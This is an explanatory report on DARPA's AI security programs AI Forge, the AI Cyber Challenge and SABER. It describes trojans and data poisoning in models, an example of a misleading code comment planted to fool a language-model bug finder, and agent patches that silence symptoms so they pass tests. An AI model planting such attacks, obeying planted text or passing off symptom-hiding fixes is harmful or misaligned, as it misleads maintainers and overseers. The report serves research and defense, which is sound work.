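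This list covers more than GARD and TrojAI did together, but reviewing a pitch is different from testing a defense. A developer can use a five-minute video to explain how a trojan detector works and report a high score, but not to show how it performs on models the developer has never seen or against an attacker who has studied it. Both earlier programs found that performance could collapse in those conditions. An agency can pay for tests once it has picked a product, because the contracts may cover research, prototypes and evaluation as well as purchases. But each agency would have to arrange the tests itself, or share results with the others, to get what NIST's leaderboard gave everyone.

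### AI Forge takes up poisoned training data

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, ran a red-teaming pilot that attacked language models to test their use in military medicine. It identified more than 800 vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk. That total shows faults were easy to find, but it doesn't separate trivial faults from dangerous ones, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. Such a test is also unlikely to uncover a trojan, because the testers would have to find the trigger by chance.

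Of the newer programs, AI Forge comes closest to TrojAI's subject. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control, and robustness against attack. DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, which had run TrojAI's tests. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), describes university-led projects that use computing power and models from the top AI companies. That would ease one of TrojAI's constraints, since TrojAI did little or no work on models with more than seven billion parameters.

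DARPA and its partners drew up the research agenda after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They published it as a guide for researchers, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), which lists five challenges in each of the three areas. They argue that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit.

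The first robustness challenge is about data poisoning and trojans. DARPA assumes that nobody can realistically guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the whole internet. A small, constant number of manipulated files may be enough to plant a trojan, however large the training set is. Adding clean data would then make the attack harder to find without weakening it. If 500 files were enough, for example, they would make up one in 2,000 files in a set of a million, but one in 20 million in a set of 10 billion.

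The agency suggests three ways to handle data that nobody can fully check. Researchers could prove a limit on how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model. Such a proof would resemble the certified defenses against patches and would presumably hold only for attacks within its stated limits. Researchers could also develop training methods that are harder to poison, or tests that reveal a trojan's effects on a model's behavior even if nobody finds the poisoned files. TrojAI's teams also worked on detecting trojans, but mostly by examining weights or reconstructing triggers.

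Two other challenges address gaps that TrojAI left. One concerns groups of AI agents, in which an attacker who takes over one agent can use it to deceive the rest. The other concerns models that keep learning while in use. An attacker could poison such a model gradually through the data it receives, and a detector that inspects the model only once, before delivery, would miss the resulting trojan. DARPA wants ways to tell an attack from an ordinary change in the data, and to undo harmful learning without retraining the whole model.

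Like GARD, the remaining two robustness challenges address attackers who adapt. DARPA now expects the attacker to be another AI system that can probe a model thousands of times a second, and wants defenses that respond during the attack. It also wants common measures of performance under adaptive attack that are reliable enough to help officials decide whether to approve a system. These measures would restore some of the shared basis for comparison that BENGAL gave up.

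Some of the work on control would help buyers of suspect models. DARPA proposes a record of everything that went into an AI system, including any parts that other AI systems produced. Cryptographic signatures could show who released a model and whether anyone had altered it since. This would expose a sabotaged copy uploaded under a similar name, but not a trojan that the original developer had planted. DARPA also suggests running two versions of a model through the same tests and comparing their behavior, though this would miss a trojan unless the tests activated it.

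DARPA's request for information described projects lasting up to a year, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more. TrojAI needed several rounds to find out how poorly its detectors worked on new models, so a one-year project may end before anyone discovers a similar weakness.

In August 2026, the program's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. DARPA had planned to revise the agenda every six months, and the site later showed a second version with nine challenges instead of 15. A fourth area, AI assurance, covers how to verify difficult results and when to keep trusting a system. Robustness fell from five challenges to two, which GovSignals lists as "Preserve Mission Integrity Against Adaptive Adversaries" and "Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption". Poisoned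 training data could fit under either, but it no longer has a separate challenge.

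## How did the AI Cyber Challenge work, and what did it show?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). It used AI to protect ordinary software, such as programs that open PDF files or send data over the internet, whereas GARD and TrojAI tried to protect AI from attackers. Competitors built cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair security bugs without human help.

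The idea goes back to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which the teams' machines attacked one another's programs and defended their own. The organizers wrote those programs for a simplified operating system. AIxCC used real open-source software in C and Java, and its teams did not attack one another. They also had large language models, which could read the source code. Some engineers at Theori, a security company that reached the final, had belonged to Mayhem, the team that won the earlier contest.

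### One bug from start to finish

The organizers made private copies of open-source projects and planted bugs in them. They wrote most of the bugs by hand, using past bugs as inspiration, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data.

One of these projects was Commons Compress, a Java library for opening archives such as zip files. An archive stores a name and location for each file, and ".." in a location means "go up one folder". A malicious archive can use this to write files outside the folder the user chose, so careful programs reject such locations. But an attacker can disguise "../" as "%2e%2e%2f", which means the same thing in the encoding that web addresses use. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest analysis of the contest, describes a planted bug of this type. The fix was to decode the location before tidying it up.

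This bug was in a "delta" challenge, in which a system receives a program along with a set of recent changes (166 lines in this case) and then has six hours to find a bug in the changes. In a "full" challenge, it has 12 hours to search the whole program. All the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that supplies instructions for building more than 1,000 open-source programs, as well as harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs to the software.

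Most systems search for bugs in two ways at once, by fuzzing and by having a language model read the code. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and checks for crashes. Engineers also build in extra checks, called sanitizers, to catch errors that wouldn't crash the program by themselves. Fuzzing is a poor way to find the Commons Compress bug because random changes are unlikely to produce a correctly encoded path. A language model can work out from the code what the input has to look like.

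Theori (2025) described how its system, RoboDuck, does this. In a delta challenge, two language-model agents read the changes, and one of them gets a version with apparently irrelevant code removed. In a full challenge, models read the code one function at a time and also in larger chunks. Infer, a conventional tool, adds warnings about C code, but about 99.9% of these were false alarms.

RoboDuck filters the reports in two stages to save money. A model first rates how likely each one is to be real, at about $0.001 per report. An agent then investigates at most the top 20%, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, this would cost up to about $1,010, compared with about $5,000 for investigating them all.

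Another agent tries to prove the bug is real by building an input that crashes the program or sets off a sanitizer. The contest called such an input a proof of vulnerability. The agent writes a short program that turns meaningful values, such as a username, into the exact bytes the harness expects. Three language models work on the same bug in parallel until one succeeds. RoboDuck also passes their attempts to the fuzzer, which sometimes caused the crash before the models did.

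Meanwhile, a patching agent changes the source code. RoboDuck rebuilds the program and runs the proof again. If the program still crashes, the agent starts over, with the input that crashed it as an extra test. All but one of the finalists' systems also ran the project's own tests to check that a patch hadn't broken anything else.

### How the organizers kept score

A proof was worth up to two points and a patch up to six, because a patch solves the maintainers' problem and a proof alone gives them more work. The organizers also sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false, and gave up to one point for a correct verdict on each.

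Points for all three fell steadily with time:

score = weight × τ, where τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × time allowed)

An immediate answer therefore earned full points, and an answer at the deadline earned half.

A team could also earn a bonus for a "bundle", which grouped a proof, a patch and a bug report for the same bug. Pairing a proof with a patch earned half their combined score. Linking the bug report to the proof added one point, and linking it to the patch added two. If any pairing was wrong, the team lost the points it would have gained.

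Finally, the organizers multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. Suppose a team proves a bug 1.5 hours into a six-hour challenge. Then τ = 0.5 + 4.5/12 = 0.875, and the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. A patch submitted three hours into the challenge earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Correctly pairing the two adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The table shows how wrong submissions would reduce that total.

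| Accurate submissions | Wrong submissions | r | Accuracy factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 8.79 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.22 |

The formula allows a fair amount of error but penalizes spam, because the organizers wanted to give teams room to experiment without rewarding them for flooding maintainers with bad reports.

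A patch counted as correct only if it stopped every known proof of the bug, including proofs from rival teams and the organizers. In the semifinal, teams had been allowed to submit patches only for bugs they had proved themselves, which penalized systems that were better at repairing bugs than finding them.

### Three ways to build a system

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with Buttercup, and Theori came third with RoboDuck.

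The figures in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The patch counts leave out duplicates and are calculated from each team's submissions and accuracy rate.

| | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Points lost to the accuracy factor | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Correct patches | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
| Spending on computing and language models | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
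| Spending per correct patch | $3,300 | $2,100 | $1,600 |
| Prize | $4 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

Team Atlanta included any technique that found something the others missed. Its system, Atlantis, ran several independent bug finders, which shared promising inputs, and eight patching agents with different designs. It moved on as soon as one agent produced a patch that passed the checks. Language models give different answers on different attempts, so running many of them can help, but only if software can check the answers. Team Atlanta used crashes and sanitizers to confirm a bug, and tested a patch by rerunning the input that had triggered the bug. It described a patch that passed as only "likely correct", because a change can stop one crash without fixing the underlying fault.

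Trail of Bits gave language models a smaller role. Its engineers divided each problem into fixed steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. They avoided expensive reasoning models because they thought cheaper ones would be good enough if the problem was well divided. In Buttercup's patching component, separate agents find the cause of a bug, write the patch and study failed attempts.

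Theori did the opposite, using models for every step and keeping fuzzing as a backup. It expected RoboDuck to improve "for free" as models got better. RoboDuck earned the most points for finding Java bugs, but two-thirds of its patches were wrong or redundant. It submitted most of these in bursts on one or two challenges. Before penalties, it had 227 points to Buttercup's 220, so without them Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more.

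### What the systems found

For the semifinal in August 2024, the organizers ran nearly 40 systems on altered versions of five programs, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and the web server Nginx. The top seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final, according to DARPA (2024). In return, they had to agree to release their systems as open source.

According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the final's scored round began on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Nobody could intervene once the round started, and the systems had no general internet access.

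| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 59 | 63, first announced as 70 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real bugs announced | 1 | 18 |

At the DEF CON hacking conference that August, program manager Andrew Carney announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted bugs (77%) and patched 61%. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the number of planted bugs to 63. The numbers found and patched did not change, so both percentages rose.

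Zhang and colleagues also count 63 bugs, in 48 challenges based on 24 projects. They leave out five challenges that the organizers didn't score because they hadn't provided harnesses for them. Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* give 53 challenges and 28 projects. The five unscored challenges explain both differences and may also explain the seven missing bugs, although DARPA gave no reason for the correction.

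The total of 54 combines the results of seven systems. Buttercup alone found 28 bugs, according to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. The improvement since the semifinal has several possible causes. The language models and the teams' software had a year to get better, but the bugs were also different, and the teams had more freedom to set up their own computers.

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, while Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, including 12 that were patched. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics, a company that checked the findings before reporting them to maintainers, reproduced 27.

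Not all of the real bugs were serious. Of the 15 in Java that Zhang and colleagues list, 14 made a program run out of memory or nest too many function calls. Such bugs can crash a program but don't usually let an attacker take it over. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, warn users to expect any type of error when processing documents, so they don't treat such a crash as a security problem. Woeste suggested that cyber reasoning systems should check a project's security policy before reporting a bug.

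### The price of a fixed bug

Carney put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, meaning a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people for reporting bugs.

That comparison makes the systems look better than they were. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so an average of $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, including incorrect ones, after removing duplicates. DARPA's average probably includes many repeated proofs of the same bugs. One finalist, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single bug.

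The top three teams spent $1,600 to $3,300 per correct patch, which is a better guide to the cost of a repair. That is still low by the standards of professional security work, but it excludes the engineers' time and the cost of checking the patches afterward.

The prizes cost far more than the computing. The final paid $8.5 million, bringing the contest's total prize money to more than $29 million, according to DARPA (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in language-model credits, $50,000 for each finalist team, for developing their systems. In the scored round, five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their language-model allowance, so money for models wasn't the main constraint.

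### Why Atlantis won

The main reason was that Atlantis kept working. It scored in all seven phases of the final, whereas Buttercup stopped scoring after the third and RoboDuck after the fourth. Many of the bugs in the later phases were easy to find, so a system that was still running could earn many points.

To measure how hard the bugs were, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, which found 34 of the 63. They also gave two simple patching agents a proof of each bug. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, fixed 33 using a model from February 2025, and the other agent fixed 31. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

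The fuzzer ran only on harnesses that could reach a bug, and the patching agents didn't have to find the proofs themselves. A finalist's system may have had a harder task, because it had to choose among as many as 55 harnesses and handle dozens of bugs at once.

Most of the failures were ordinary engineering problems. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, which filled some systems' disks or memory. One planted bug crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each proof only once discarded correct ones. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each bug, and building Wireshark took most of that time. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, scored well for finding bugs but earned only 14 points for patches because the software that submitted them had a fault.

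Language models still helped. The finalists found 22 planted bugs that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, where the fuzzer had found only four of 23. FuzzingBrain, which combined plain fuzzing with language models and little else, found several of these. But 15 of the 22 were in delta challenges, so the models were most useful when they were given a bug's rough location.

Some of the analysts came from institutions with teams in the final, including Georgia Tech, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which helped organize the contest. They had unusually good access to the data, but they also had a stake in the contest. Still, their finding that reliability mattered more than clever techniques is not obviously self-serving.

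### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can stop the crash and pass the project's tests but still be bad. Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers read the simple agents' patches that had passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other agent's 57.

Some of these patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might limit how many times an endless loop could repeat instead of fixing the mistake that kept it going. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch for an image library gave pixels at the edge of a picture the wrong color, and none of the project's tests covered that.

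The finalists mostly did better, though their accuracy rates came from the contest's own checks, not a full manual review. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or had a language model study failed attempts.

Newer models still have trouble patching difficult bugs. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated bugs from real software. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the bug and caused no unwanted change in the program. Both models had low success rates. The bugs were unusually difficult, so the results don't show how often the models fail on routine ones.

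### What became of the systems

All seven teams released their code, but most outsiders couldn't easily use it. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code more than six months after the final. The systems were designed for cloud infrastructure that the organizers had since shut down, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Three teams had released versions that could run on one computer, and a fourth had published a guide to doing so. But nobody could combine the best bug finder from one system with the best patcher from another.

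Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS to solve this. It gives different systems a common interface, lets them share their findings, and stops them when they reach a spending limit. They adapted Atlantis to work with it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. By the time Woeste wrote, Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine. FuzzingBrain had found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers had fixed 36. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now hosts both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain.

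DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real software. The teams found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 when the scheme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That works out at $10,000 per vulnerability, several times the computing cost of a correct patch in the final.

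The contest's stated purpose was to make critical infrastructure safer, but the companies that run it have been slower to take part. Theori had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others couldn't get permission to use them. Trail of Bits had more success in a project on medical devices with the Department of Health and Human Services. But the software in those devices usually comes as machine code without the source, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system.

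DARPA has also become a customer. In September 2026 it chose Xint.io, which has the same name as the commercial version of Theori's system, to look for vulnerabilities in messaging apps the military uses, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

### AI bug-finding by late 2026

After the final, Carney called the results "the new floor" and predicted rapid improvement, Axios reported. His prediction had come true by November 2026, when OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which lets an ordinary user take complete control of a computer. The software confirmed the flaws and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*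 (2026).

OpenAI paid slightly less to find and patch a real kernel flaw than the cheapest of the top three finalists had paid to patch a planted bug a year earlier. The finalists have argued that their open-source tools are much cheaper than the big AI companies' products. OpenAI's result weakens that argument, although the model it used wasn't available to the public, and few maintainers could afford a $1.2 million bill.

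As bugs became easier to find, maintainers struggled to keep up with the reports. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticized Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying fixes. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, November 2026) described a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

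DARPA anticipated this problem in its scoring rules, which gave a patch three times as many points as a proof of a vulnerability and penalized reports that would waste a maintainer's time.

### Did the contest test the AI itself?

AIxCC's scoring rules covered only proofs, patches, verdicts on bug reports and bundles. Systems earned no points for resisting manipulation, although the competition is sometimes grouped with adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models. An attacker who expected a language model to read some code could, for example, add a comment saying that a dangerous function had already passed a security review. A system that relied on the comment would miss the bug. No such trick appears in the published descriptions of the 63 planted bugs.

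The isolated network also protected the systems from outside attackers, and rival teams couldn't attack them as they had in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

The five false bug reports came closest to testing whether a system was easy to mislead. Atlantis wrongly accepted two of them. But the reports represented the ordinary mistakes of code-checking tools and weren't designed to exploit a weakness in a language model.

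A few of the bugs the organizers planted resembled trojans, because they were backdoors hidden in ordinary programs. Three of them contained the word "flag", and a patching agent only had to delete them. Neither the finalists nor the simple agents patched a better-disguised backdoor in Apache POI. These backdoors were all in source code that a person could read, not in a model's weights.

The contest also lacked adaptive attacks like those that had exposed weak defenses in GARD. The organizers tested each patch with proofs from teams that had never seen it. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future contest could let systems attack one another's patches. That would test the patches more severely, but it would still take a separate test to find out whether someone could fool the AI that wrote them.

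## Why does DARPA still pay for attacks on vision systems?

The US armed forces are starting to buy vehicles and drones that navigate themselves using the kinds of model GARD studied, and nobody knows how well the known attacks would work on them in the field. To find out, DARPA began Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) in 2025, about a year after GARD's planned end. The program pays companies to attack such machines in realistic military exercises.

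DARPA gave notice of the SABER program on January 30 (SAM Daily, *Future Program*, 2025) and issued its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), on March 12. It wanted to test systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, and that timeline looks about right. In June 2026, the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, for nearly $20 million (Williams, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*, 2026). *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a test at Fort Knox of robots that can also coordinate their attacks.

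### What the laboratory left out

Researchers had demonstrated adversarial patches, data poisoning and model theft (copying a model or reconstructing it from its outputs), but only in simulations or tightly controlled physical settings. DARPA thought these results might be misleading for two reasons.

Many experiments assume that the attacker has the model's weights and can change its input directly, whereas an enemy would first have to get the weights or manage without them. Experiments also often use single pictures, but on a battlefield the camera and the target both move, the light and weather change, and the sensor's own processing alters the image. Some of these effects had already degraded the printed patches in GARD's APRICOT photographs.

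DARPA therefore treated the published success rates as an upper limit and asked how close an attacker could get in practice. The true limit may be higher, because a real enemy can also combine methods that researchers usually study separately. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, said nobody had fully explored how an adversary could "combine these things to cause real harm".

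The Pentagon had no routine way to test the security of its AI systems. It tests the cybersecurity of its systems in six steps, ending with a mock attack. Bastian (2025) told bidders that for AI, the Pentagon had only outlined the security requirements and likely points of attack, and looked for weaknesses in isolation. It had no suitable test range and no guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

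*White paper* (2026), on adapting civilian research for defense, argues more strongly for such tests, on the grounds that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is present.

But field tests are expensive and can't cover many conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 10,782 simulated scenarios but, for practical reasons, only a limited set of trials with a real vehicle. The vehicle's perception got worse in much the way the simulations had predicted. This suggests that a few field tests can show whether a simulation is trustworthy, and the simulation can then cover conditions nobody has time to test outdoors.

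### Attacking more than the model

Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". His slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere with a battlefield system:

- the surroundings in which it collects training data
- its sensors
- the link from the sensors to the database
- the database
- the model itself
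- the stream of data that reaches the model in use
- the model's answers, which can reveal information about the model or its training data
- the scene in front of the sensors, where an attacker can place a patch or a trojan's trigger

This list includes the patches GARD studied, the trojans TrojAI studied, and data poisoning, which concerned both programs. SABER treats them as possible steps in a longer attack, which DARPA calls an AI kill chain.

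The steps can use different methods. Physical methods change an object or its surroundings. Cyber methods break into computers, and electronic warfare uses radio waves, light or other emissions to interfere with sensors or data links. Adversarial AI involves calculating which input will fool a model. For example, a team might use a cyber intrusion to copy a model's weights, use them to design a better patch, and then have to print a patch that still works in glare and from a distance.

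DARPA accepts any of these methods as long as the attack does its damage through the AI. An attacker may break into a vehicle's computer and corrupt the pictures its model receives so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but may not take over the steering directly or use ordinary jamming.

This rule keeps the program from repeating existing cybersecurity tests, but it also means SABER won't show whether an enemy would bother to attack the AI when jamming or shooting might be easier. Drones provide the best argument that an enemy would. Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, so engineers are adding AI that lets it finish its mission alone. Once they succeed, the AI's perception becomes a more attractive target.

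Other researchers have called for broader tests. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that a red team can't imitate real attackers if it tests only the AI or only the ordinary software, because attackers don't care about the distinction. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that testers of generative AI look for flaws in individual models and overlook the systems and people around them. SABER largely meets these objections, although its ban on ordinary cyber effects preserves part of the distinction between AI and ordinary software.

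### Who attacks what

Several companies develop the attack techniques, and another contractor combines them into a toolkit that people other than the inventors can use. These contractors form the red team together with a government team, which plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The government team may include national laboratories and university-affiliated research centers. Separate blue teams supply the vehicles and try to make them perform well.

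Bastian wants to eventually have a software agent that takes information about a system and recommends techniques to try. Without one, a red team facing an unfamiliar vehicle would have to choose among many tools by experience or at random.

The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance, but it does get general information about its target. DARPA planned to vary the amount, from full knowledge of the model to very little, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Comparing the results could show how much an attacker gains from stealing the weights, which most laboratory studies don't measure because they assume the theft has already happened.

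DARPA also refused to promise that a SABER blue team would train its models on data the red team had poisoned, so a poisoning attack can fail because nobody uses the data. In TrojAI, by contrast, NIST made sure that every poisoned data set produced a working trojan.

In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain to a destination. It is likely to have ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed. Perception errors affect its estimate of which ground is safe to cross, and so how fast it drives.

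The second exercise involves a drone with rotors that flies reconnaissance or strike missions. It has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. The main measure here is how often the drone completes its mission.

These measures are more useful than GARD's detection scores, which could not show whether missing an object would have affected a mission. But speed might not reveal an attack that hid an obstacle, since the vehicle could keep driving at full speed until it crashed.

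DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider several sensors at once. In GARD's simulated streets, a second sensor had helped mainly when the attacker couldn't tamper with it, so a vehicle with five kinds of sensor should be a hard target. The drone has fewer sensors to fool, but its path is harder to predict than a ground vehicle's because it can approach from any direction.

Bastian chose two such different machines hoping that methods that work on both will also work on new battlefield systems. Two is a small sample, however, and detectors that worked in one round of TrojAI had often failed in another.

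### How DARPA scores the attackers

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. DARPA then wants its score to rise 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline in the later experiments. The score, called AI red team effectiveness, is:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

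P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add to 1. A quick, cheap attack that does a lot of damage makes the denominator small and the score high.

Suppose the baseline attack cuts a vehicle's speed to 80% of normal and takes 60% of the maximum time and cost. The table shows how some alternatives would score under two sets of weights.

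| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE, equal weights | ARTE, 80% of weight on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| Same damage, half the time and cost | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.14 (+43%) | 1.43 (+9%) |
| More damage, same time and cost | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.76 (+18%) | 1.92 (+46%) |
| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 (+100%) | 1.25 (−5%) |

With equal weights, the red team could meet the 40% target without slowing the vehicle any further, and could double its score by mounting no attack. Putting most of the weight on performance fixes both problems. DARPA's call left the weights open so that they could be adapted to each exercise, which means an ARTE score can't be interpreted without them. It would be better to look at the score's parts separately, as with TrojAI's fidelity score.

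Bastian's slides also describe the inverse of the score as a stand-in for security risk. This seems backward, because the red team scores high against a system that is easy to attack, which makes the inverse low.

The program's hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools will assess a system better than a team without them. The planned experiments can't fully test this, because the same red team attacks the same type of vehicle four times and will probably improve with practice even if the tools don't help. The blue team is also trying to improve its vehicle, and the terrain gets harder. Dividing each result by the vehicle's performance without an attack corrects for some of these changes, but only a second red team, with the old tools, could separate the effects of tools and practice.

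### From general defenses to particular machines

Matt Turek of DARPA said GARD was "focused on building defenses", in the remarks DefenseScoop reported in 2024. But DARPA told SABER's bidders that it was "not interested in defense". SABER's red team will tell the blue teams what it finds, but the program does not include making the blue teams' vehicles more robust.

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
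| Target | Models in general, mainly for vision, with military systems excluded | An autonomous ground vehicle and a drone, including their sensors, data and software |
| Output | Defenses, testing software and public data | A red team, its toolkit and its procedures |
| Attacks | Published ones | Existing and new ones, including combinations with cyber and electronic warfare |
| Test setting | Mostly software | Exercises with working machines outdoors |
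| Measure of success | Share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers | Damage to the machine's performance, along with the attack's time and cost |
| Publication | Open | DARPA must approve it, and some of the work is secret |

GARD researchers studied whether a defense could work against many kinds of attack. SABER is meant to measure how much harm a capable attacker could do to a particular machine, which is closer to what an officer needs to know before sending that machine into battle. The results may be out of date once the manufacturer changes a sensor or retrains the model, which is one reason DARPA wants to leave behind a team and a toolkit that can repeat the tests.

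The military also has a clearer use for SABER's results than it had for GARD's. DARPA said the intended recipients include the Pentagon's office for operational testing, U.S. Cyber Command, and an Army office for simulation and training. GARD's tools went to the CDAO, which then had to find users for them.

SABER could also help the military attack other countries' AI. When a bidder asked about methods for attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that such methods were "certainly within scope".

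The secrecy is easy to justify, since publishing a flaw in a military drone would help anyone trying to stop the drone. But it also prevents the kind of outside scrutiny that showed that some of GARD's defenses were weaker than their inventors had thought. If SABER's red team fails to stop a vehicle, outside researchers won't be able to check whether the vehicle was robust or the attacks were poor.

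### Are language models included?

DARPA limited the targets in SABER to discriminative AI, meaning models that interpret data, for example by naming the objects in a picture, rather than generating text or images. It expected near-term military systems to use these models most. When a bidder asked whether the exercises would include any language models or other foundation models (large, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), the agency answered "No". It told another bidder to assume that a drone would carry a small discriminative model.

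Experience attacking language models could still help a bidder, because some of the methods might carry over. The agency also did not rule out using a language model as a tool, for instance in Bastian's planned software agent.

Bastian explained the choice to SIGNAL Media by saying that companies were already red teaming their language models but weren't doing the same for "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems. Millions of customers will complain to a chatbot's developer about its faults, but few people outside the armed forces have a reason to find out whether a patch can stop an off-road military vehicle.

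### Contracts, but no public results

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the known contracts date from 2026. Federal Compass' *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Awarded Contracts* lists a January 20 agreement with Concurrent Technologies Corporation, with about $580,000 committed. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on February 1, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin's contract was worth $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, lists 51 bids.

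In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is developing physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous machines, and will take part in the field tests. The public notices don't identify the contractor that will build the toolkit.

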